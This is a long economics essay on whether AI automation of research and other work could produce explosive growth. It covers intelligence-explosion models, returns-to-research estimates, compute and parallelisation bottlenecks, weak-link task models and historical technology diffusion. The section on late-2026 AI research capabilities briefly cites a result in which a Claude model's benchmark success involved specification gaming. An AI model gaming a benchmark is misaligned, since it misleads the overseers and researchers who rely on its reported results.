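The ratio r is the returns to research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured diminishing returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and farming and drug development also needed growing research effort to keep improving at the same pace. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that Bloom and his colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32 for TFP in the whole US economy. At that value, research effort must grow by about 3 percent a year, doubling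 every 22 years, to sustain TFP growth of 1 percent a year. If research effort stopped growing and λ were one, the TFP growth rate would halve by the time TFP had risen by a quarter.

### Researchers that can be built

An AI system that could do research would free the number of researchers from the size of the population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the amount of AI research labour as L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research and A now measures the efficiency of AI software. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

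growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−b)

This is the equation for accelerating growth from the first section, with e equal to λ − b. If r is below one, each improvement in software adds too few researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, and progress slows. If r is above one, progress accelerates towards a singularity even with no additional chips.

The number of such researchers could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times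 too high or too low, and it assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

Aghion and colleagues give conditions under which research by machines would produce a singularity in the output of the whole economy. Suppose that machines do a share f of all research, that λ equals one, and that the capital stock rises by 1 percent. Research effort rises by f percent, and technology can eventually rise by f/b percent. Investing part of the extra output multiplies the effect by 1/(1−θ), as in Zeira's model, where θ is capital's share of income. Growth explodes if

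f / ((1 − θ) × b) > 1

because 1 percent more capital then leads to more than 1 percent of further capital. Research doesn't have to be fully automated. With b equal to one and θ at 0.4, machines would have to do 60 percent of it. But an r of 0.32 implies a b of 3.1, and in that case even full automation of research gives only 0.54. Progress would speed up for a time and then slow down again, as long as people still did the production work.

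Aghion and colleagues add that essential research steps that are hard to improve can prevent an explosion in growth. They also describe how AI could reduce growth. If some steps still need people, and AI makes it easier for rivals to take an inventor's customers, firms may invest less in human research.

Erdil and Besiroglu, both at the research organisation Epoch AI, collected the arguments for explosive growth as they stood in 2023 and identified three drivers, one of which was the feedback from research. Their condition matches that of Aghion and colleagues with f equal to one, and they express it as a minimum weight in production for the inputs that investment can build. With r at 0.32, that weight must exceed 0.68. If AI could replace workers, the weight would be close to one, so they expected research and production together to accelerate growth.

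The second driver was how quickly firms could add AI workers, even with fixed technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that $15,000 of hardware could do as many calculations as a human brain. If software used those calculations as well as a brain does, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. The last driver was a burst of growth from automating many tasks quickly. If automation raised output tenfold in ten years, for instance, growth would average 26 percent a year over that decade, whatever happened afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

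### Feedback through software, chips and the rest of the economy

A single value of b for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Chips have improved far more than most products for the research that went into them, and AI runs on chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In a technological feedback loop, better software and better chips produce more AI labour, which improves software and chips further. In an economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if

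fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − θ) × bA) > 1

The share of the work that AI does is fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in research on all other technology. Each research field has its own b, the percentage by which research effort must rise for every 1 percent improvement to keep progress steady. The labour share, 1 − θ, is about 0.6.

The condition sums the ways a 1 percent rise in AI labour leads to further AI labour. Software research effort rises by fS percent, which improves software by fS/bS percent and lets the same chips do that much more work. Hardware research adds fH/bH percent in the same way. In production, the extra AI labour raises output by fY percent once investment has caught up, so the economy can buy that many more chips. Other research raises TFP, which also raises output and lets the economy buy more chips. If the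 total exceeds 1 percent, each round of the loop adds more AI labour than the last.

| Work that AI does | Assumed b | AI labour gained from 1 percent more AI labour, under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Production | – | 1 percent |
| Software research | 1 | 1 percent |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 percent |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.54 percent |
| All four | – | 7.54 percent |

If AI does the same share of the work in all four areas, progress accelerates once that share exceeds 1/7.54, or 13 percent. Automating 20 percent of hardware research alone would reach the boundary between steady and accelerating progress, because 0.2 divided by 0.2 is one. Fully automating software research alone also gives exactly one. So does fully automating production alone, which agrees with the previous section's finding that self-copying machines with a fixed technology grow at a constant rate.

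Two-thirds of the total comes from hardware research, so the 13 percent depends heavily on bH. With a bH of 0.2, research effort must rise 18-fold to keep progress steady while chips improve almost two million times over, which is roughly the record of the past half-century. If chips are now approaching physical limits, further progress may be much harder. With a bH of one, the share AI has to do everywhere rises to 28 percent, and automating hardware research alone is then enough only if AI does all of it.

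The condition also does not determine when a singularity would happen. Just above the boundary, growth accelerates so slowly that a singularity could be centuries away. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and it reaches a singularity within six years. With the values in the table, the sum is 1.33, so the 5 percent automation in other sectors moves the economy from the boundary to well past it.

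The six-year figure assumes that AI does all software research, which it does not yet do, so it is not a forecast from today. It also assumes that human and machine tasks are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of one. A lower elasticity creates bottlenecks, but Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

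Whether software research could accelerate by itself depends on whether r is above or below one. When λ is one, r equals 1/bS. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several published ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
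| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Leading AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r for software are above one, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, r for software can be lower because the other sectors also contribute to the sum. With 5 percent automation in those sectors, the sum stays above one as long as r for software exceeds about 0.67. Every central estimate is above that threshold, though three of the ranges extend below it.

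Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a b of 1.01. Recent software improvements have halved the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. In the same equation, efficiency becomes infinite two months later, which is impossible, so the model must fail soon after the period they use it for, if not before.

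A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. In Jones's equation, λ represents duplicated work, so it should be one or less. If λ is one and r stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the size of r matters more than the odd λ. There are reasons to think the estimates of r are too high. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Computing power was also growing quickly during the years they studied, and some methods work well only in large models, so part of what looks like a return to research may be a return to bigger computers. However, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes them too low.

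Tadepalli questions the assumption that many weak researchers can replace one good one. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot. In this model, for software progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power, AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough, because the tasks left to people otherwise limit research. The computing power it needs for each task also has to fall fast enough, because the same chips have to cover more work as AI takes on more tasks.

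Tadepalli measures the spread to new tasks by the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete in half of their attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the 96 tasks behind the measure are typical of research, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for only about half of this progress, and more computing power for the rest, but the software half alone is fast enough in the central estimate.

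The case of running costs is harder to decide. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, which gives the r of 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. The available data therefore cannot settle the question, though the 49 percent depends on the ranges chosen and is not a probability. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

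### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, a fixed number of chips limits progress however many AI researchers a company runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so changes in the firms' mix of chips and staff should show how easily one replaces the other.

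The simpler version of the estimate gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of 2.58, which means that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips quite easily, perhaps by designing better experiments. The other version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet firms spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips at all.

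An explosion from software alone requires only that r exceed one if the higher elasticity is right. If the elasticity is below one, ideas must become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion, but learning more from small experiments would help.

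Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. Both rest on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used to train models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, the error could badly distort the version with large experiments.

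A shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle to the wider feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe, because more output pays for more chips. This already happens on a small scale when an AI company spends its revenue on computing power. But new chips need factories and power stations, so this loop takes years, while a company can use better software almost at once.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

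More researchers speed up progress only if they can usefully work at the same time. But in Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any period, however short. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before starting on the next. Some steps in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work.

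Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort an organisation can use at once, and lets technology, such as tools for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise it. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has good estimates of how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

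Ord derives a similar limit from the time each round of the feedback loop takes. A large training run can take three months or more. Suppose that every new model takes three months and that the improvement factor doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. After two years and eight models, the total improvement is about 70 billion-fold, which is still finite, and it stays finite at every later date. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. Companies could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far that can go. Ord's argument rules out infinite output, which nobody expected, but allows growth far above 30 percent a year.

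### What AI researchers can do in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the routine work at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. This spending measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*).

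AI agents are good at finding small improvements that a computer can score quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days. About 20 of them combined to cut training time by around 11 percent. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 improved on the best known method for quickly training a small image-recognition network, where earlier models had made only minor changes.

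AI agents have done much worse at inventing methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Their starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and every technique that worked resembled a published one.

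Agents also struggled when they had to choose their own direction. In an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. These tests are a few months old, and the models are improving quickly. Still, the tests suggest that the share of work AI completes is a poor guide to f in the growth models, because choosing what to try is among the tasks still left to people.

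Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure AI ability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 percent per point since people began using coding agents, and is rising. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, describe the calculation as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

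Such an acceleration might stop early if AI improved only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes only one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and further progress on that process saves little more.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not speed up output growth. The feedback behind that acceleration requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, while output depends on a much wider range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could plausibly surpass human researchers at writing faster training programs, where a computer can check every attempt, but still lack the data to become as good at other practical work.

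## How tasks that resist automation hold back growth

If AI improves much faster at some kinds of work than at others, total output comes to depend on the work that improves slowly. Economists call a necessary task of this kind a weak link. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Michael Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring" theory of economic development after those seals. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) uses weak links to help explain why income per person is more than 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest.

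In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones applies the idea to AI. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, so people's productivity has grown far more slowly than computing power. Jones therefore expects the largest gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Harm could come sooner, because an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might let someone hack the financial system. Jones and those who expect explosive growth disagree mostly about speed. Jones believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

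### The formula for combining tasks

Task models usually combine the output of many tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = (a₁ × y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and y₁, y₂, … are the outputs of the separate tasks. The weights a₁, a₂, … add up to one. If we choose units so that every task's output starts at one, total output also starts at one, and each weight equals that task's share of total cost.

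When σ is one half, the exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to

1/Y = a₁/y₁ + a₂/y₂ + …

Suppose that machines take over a group of tasks with a combined cost share of s, and that the output of those tasks becomes unlimited. Their part of the sum falls from s to zero, and it can't fall any further. The other tasks still contribute 1 − s, so

1/Y = 1 − s, which means Y = 1/(1 − s)

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Unlimited output of half of all tasks by cost would double total output, and unlimited output of 90 percent would raise it tenfold. More generally, when the elasticity σ is below one, unlimited output of tasks that make up a share s of costs multiplies total output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which is finite unless s is 100 percent. When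 σ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

So far nobody has changed jobs. Suppose instead that people did all the tasks at the start, and that those whom machines replace move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. All the workers are now on a fraction 1 − s of the tasks, so the output of each remaining task rises to 1/(1 − s):

1/Y = (1 − s) / (1/(1 − s)) = (1 − s)², which means Y = 1/(1 − s)²

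This is why output grew by 2 percent a year in Trammell and Korinek's example, in which machines took over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The table shows the factor by which total output rises.

| Cost share of tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
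| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that pay for all cognitive work is about a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth if everyone else carried on as before. If the displaced office workers moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, GDP would rise by nearly half.

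Published figures don't all assume the same elasticity of substitution (σ). Jones's figure of 2 percent for software implies a σ of 0.5. But Conversable Economist reports from the journal version of the essay that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, which implies a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, GDP would double.

### Why spending shifts to whatever improves slowly

The formula also determines how spending is divided among tasks. With σ at one half, a task's share of total spending is a × Y/y, so the share falls when that task's output grows faster than total output. Suppose machine-made goods and human services each start with half of all spending. If the output of goods rises tenfold and the output of services stays the same, total output rises by 82 percent, while the share of spending on goods falls to 9 percent and the share on services rises to 91 percent.

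This shift is Baumol's cost disease, named after the American economist William Baumol. Teachers' wages have to keep up with what factories pay, or too few people would teach. If factory workers produce more every year and each teacher still teaches the same number of children, schooling becomes more expensive relative to factory goods. People don't want to give up schooling, so they spend a growing share of their income on it.

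Growth then slows, because total growth is the average of each task's growth, weighted by its share of costs. If goods output grows by 20 percent a year and services by 0.5 percent, total output grows by about 10 percent a year at first, when spending is split about evenly between them. Once services take 91 percent of spending, total output grows by only about 2.3 percent a year, even though factories are improving as fast as before. Aghion and colleagues applied this to AI, and Jones's summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* is that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

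### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task, while people hardly do. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate was in 1950. This leads to an equation for TFP growth:

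TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline includes people's own improvement at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth.

To use the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no official statistics record. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, such as assembling engines or fitting windshields. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task was automated. The average for private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

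When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes labour more productive even if nobody gets better at anything. Jones and Tonetti find that this effect accounts for all the growth in labour's productivity since 1950, and that without it, labour's productivity would have fallen by at least 0.1 percent a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, since 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1 ≈ 1.2.

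They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. The faster improvement of machines would have applied to a shrinking share of the economy, and TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Most of the benefit of better machines since 1950 therefore came from using them for more kinds of work.

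The 87 percent estimate depends on the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, which would mean that TFP would have fallen after 1950 if automation had been frozen. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer provides evidence that freezing automation would have reduced growth much. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That version also put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more in every industry, compared with 3 in the March version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, which would show how consistent the answers are, but not whether they are correct.

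Another problem is that the comparison assumes machines would have improved just as fast if firms had been unable to use them for anything new. Inventors would presumably have worked on other things, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge.

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds it up. The new ideas then improve machines and make more automation worthwhile. Without weak links, this feedback could make growth explode quickly.

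In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, machines keep improving at tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth in output per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti run three variants, in which machines eventually take over every task, never take over the last 3 percent, or get ever closer to doing every task without reaching that point. The three paths are almost identical for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task, and falls to 0.5 percent a year if they can't do the last 3 percent. The 0.5 percent is the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement.

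In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The result is better read as a delay of about forty years between when all machines start improving like computers and the growth explosion than as a forecast for 2060, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice what the United States has actually had. Even this fast case takes longer than the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation of AI research.

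The figures are still changing. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13 percent in 2040 in the fast case and 3 percent late this century in the slow case.

The conclusion from these models that AI will not bring explosive growth for decades depends on three assumptions. Tasks must be poor substitutes for one another, this must still limit growth when a single kind of AI can do most of them, and machines must take over the last human tasks slowly.

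### The evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) for a whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates for labour and capital. When machines become cheaper, firms can use more of them for tasks already done by machines, or use them for tasks that people used to do. The second response makes labour and capital better substitutes than the tasks are, so the elasticity between labour and capital is an upper limit for σ. A literature survey that Jones and Tonetti cite finds an average of 0.3 for labour and capital, while two recent studies estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7, respectively.

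Spending on computers also suggests an elasticity below one. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers have taken over more work. The figures date from 2024, so they include little of the recent spending on AI data centres.

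AI may at first be a better substitute for labour than these figures suggest. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the use of computer vision, where a firm must pay a fixed cost to train a system before it can use it cheaply. In the model, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads, while labour's share of income falls and later recovers. The paper projects that by 2035 only 23 percent of firms will use the technology, but they will employ 60 percent of workers. These results are consistent with a σ of 0.3, because the elasticity between labour and AI includes the effect of moving tasks from people to machines.

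The evidence that tasks have been poor substitutes so far is therefore fairly strong, but the exact elasticity of substitution (σ) is uncertain, and the projected gain in GDP depends heavily on it. Unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by 19 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 238 percent if it is 0.75. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, a later version of the paper uses 0.2.

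### If one kind of AI can do most tasks

Even a very low elasticity slows growth only while some necessary task improves slowly. If machines could do every task and kept improving at all of them, no human weak link would remain, and output would grow as fast as in the self-copying economy described earlier. Bayesian Investor makes this objection and expects that after about 2030 the remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy. Even if the elasticity were still 0.2, the supply of workers would then no longer limit growth.

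This requires machines that can do physical work as well. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as engineering and animation already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. The argument is plausible for the software, but a robot also needs hands that are cheap, strong and sensitive enough, which skill at remote work does not provide. Bayesian Investor agrees that hardware is now the main constraint, but regards it as an ordinary engineering problem.

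Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to the people and machines that can do each task. But in the equations, a digital worker is another machine. It speeds up growth only if it can do tasks that people still do, and the model already allows for machines becoming able to do those tasks. The underlying disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do them.

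A more important change to the model would be to let people and machines do a task together. Each task in the model uses either labour or capital, so a better computer never makes a nurse faster at a nursing task. Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner in their work. If AI makes people's productivity rise faster at the tasks that hold back output, growth can speed up before machines replace anyone doing those tasks.

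### How fast machines take over the last tasks

At an elasticity of 0.3, if machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker can grow by about 2.4 percent a year, provided that there are enough machines and displaced workers find other tasks. For output per worker to grow by 30 percent a year this way, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or half of them every four years. That is about ten times the pace of automation since 1950.

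Davidson and colleagues' result on bottlenecks also depends on machines taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. The result doesn't establish whether they will, but it shows that a low elasticity is not enough to rule out an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for at least several decades. Their examples are helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. The last part of a job can take a long time to automate, as it has with self-driving cars. Jones notes that over twenty years have passed since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 robot car race.

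The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Its main evidence is how quickly AI systems have learned to complete longer tasks. Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI is taking over AI research, based on the same measure, is far above 17 percent a year, but it concerns software tasks, which AI does especially well. Bayesian Investor assumes that the trend extends to physical work. The blog also criticises Jones and Tonetti for using data that end between 2017 and 2023, too early to include most of what recent AI can do.

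Investment could also speed up the automation of the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that each new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same percentage. Coey instead expects inventors to concentrate on weak links, because these are scarce and the people who can relieve them earn the most. A firm that could automate the last tasks in house building would have a larger market than one that made spreadsheets slightly faster. Coey adds that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would change the equation for producing ideas. These criticisms are reasonable, but Coey has not built a model that includes them, and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. High rewards also don't guarantee quick success, since firms have had good reason to automate electrical repairs for decades and have not yet done so.

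AI may also automate tasks in groups. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to do several steps of a job in a row, and is more likely to do a step if it already does the one next to it. When the steps that AI could do are scattered through a job, it does fewer of them. A small improvement that lets AI do one missing step could therefore lead a firm to hand over a whole sequence. If this holds across the economy, the share of tasks that machines do may rise slowly for years and then jump, which would not happen at a steady rate of 1.7 percent a year.

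Of the three assumptions behind the weak-link argument, slow automation of the last tasks matters most and has the least evidence. The record since 1950 supports it, to the extent that ChatGPT's estimates are reliable, but that record comes from machines that engineers designed for one job at a time. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general labour, which one view puts around 2030 and the other in the 2040s or later. We should therefore learn more about which side is right from progress in robotics over the next few years than from another estimate of the elasticity.

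### Work that people want from other people

People may keep doing some tasks however good machines become, because buyers want a person to do them. People still watch humans play chess, although computers have been stronger than the best human players since the late 1990s. Jones suggests that we may choose to value art, music and sport because people are involved. Care, teaching and religious services might be similar.

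Baumol's cost disease suggests that such services would take a growing share of spending as everything else became cheap. The size of that share would depend on how willing people were to accept substitutes. Most people now hear far more recorded music than live music, because recordings cost so little. Someone who wants a human nurse at today's prices might accept a machine if the nurse cost fifty times as much.

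Even if some tasks always required people, incomes could rise a great deal before those tasks limited growth. If people did only 5 percent of the tasks they do now, each of those tasks could have 20 times as many workers. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would eventually be at least 70 times as high as today, equivalent to about 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year. This assumes that displaced workers would be as good at the remaining tasks as the people who now do them, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If nobody changed jobs, output would rise less than fourfold.

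Bayesian Investor points out that human services also limit consumption more than investment, since building more factories doesn't require dementia care or sport. New machines count towards GDP as investment. If investment stayed at 30 percent of spending and grew by 25 percent a year, while consumption grew by only 2 percent, total output would still grow by about 9 percent a year.

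## Why new technologies take decades to raise growth

A machine that can do a task raises output only once firms have bought it and reorganized work to use it. For earlier technologies this took decades, and many economists expect the same process to slow AI's effect on growth, however quickly AI's abilities improve.

The historical evidence comes from general purpose technologies, which are used in most industries and work best in combination with other inventions. Three delays slow their effect on growth. Development is the time needed to turn the invention into something most buyers would find worth having. Adoption is the time until most firms own it. Reorganisation is the time firms then need to redesign their work around it. These stages can overlap, and different ones delayed the gains from steam, electricity and computers.

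### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) estimates that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

Steam added little to British growth before 1830 because there were too few engines. In a 2003 working paper, Crafts estimates that steam supplied 160,000 horsepower in 1830, about as much as water, and that steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital. If capital earned 40 percent of national income, the engines earned about 0.6 percent of it. Even if their number had grown by 10 percent a year, they would have added only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

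Steam was slow to raise growth mainly because the engines needed more development. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power stayed cheaper for many mills. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal for the same power, but they did not pay in textile mills until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

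Crafts also calculated what cheaper steam power was worth. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at constant prices. Britain used 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so it saved about £38 million that year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Investment in engines and railways added more, but steam's total contribution was always modest. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities, which steam engines made possible. Crafts thinks these benefits came mostly after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier.

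### Electric motors and computers

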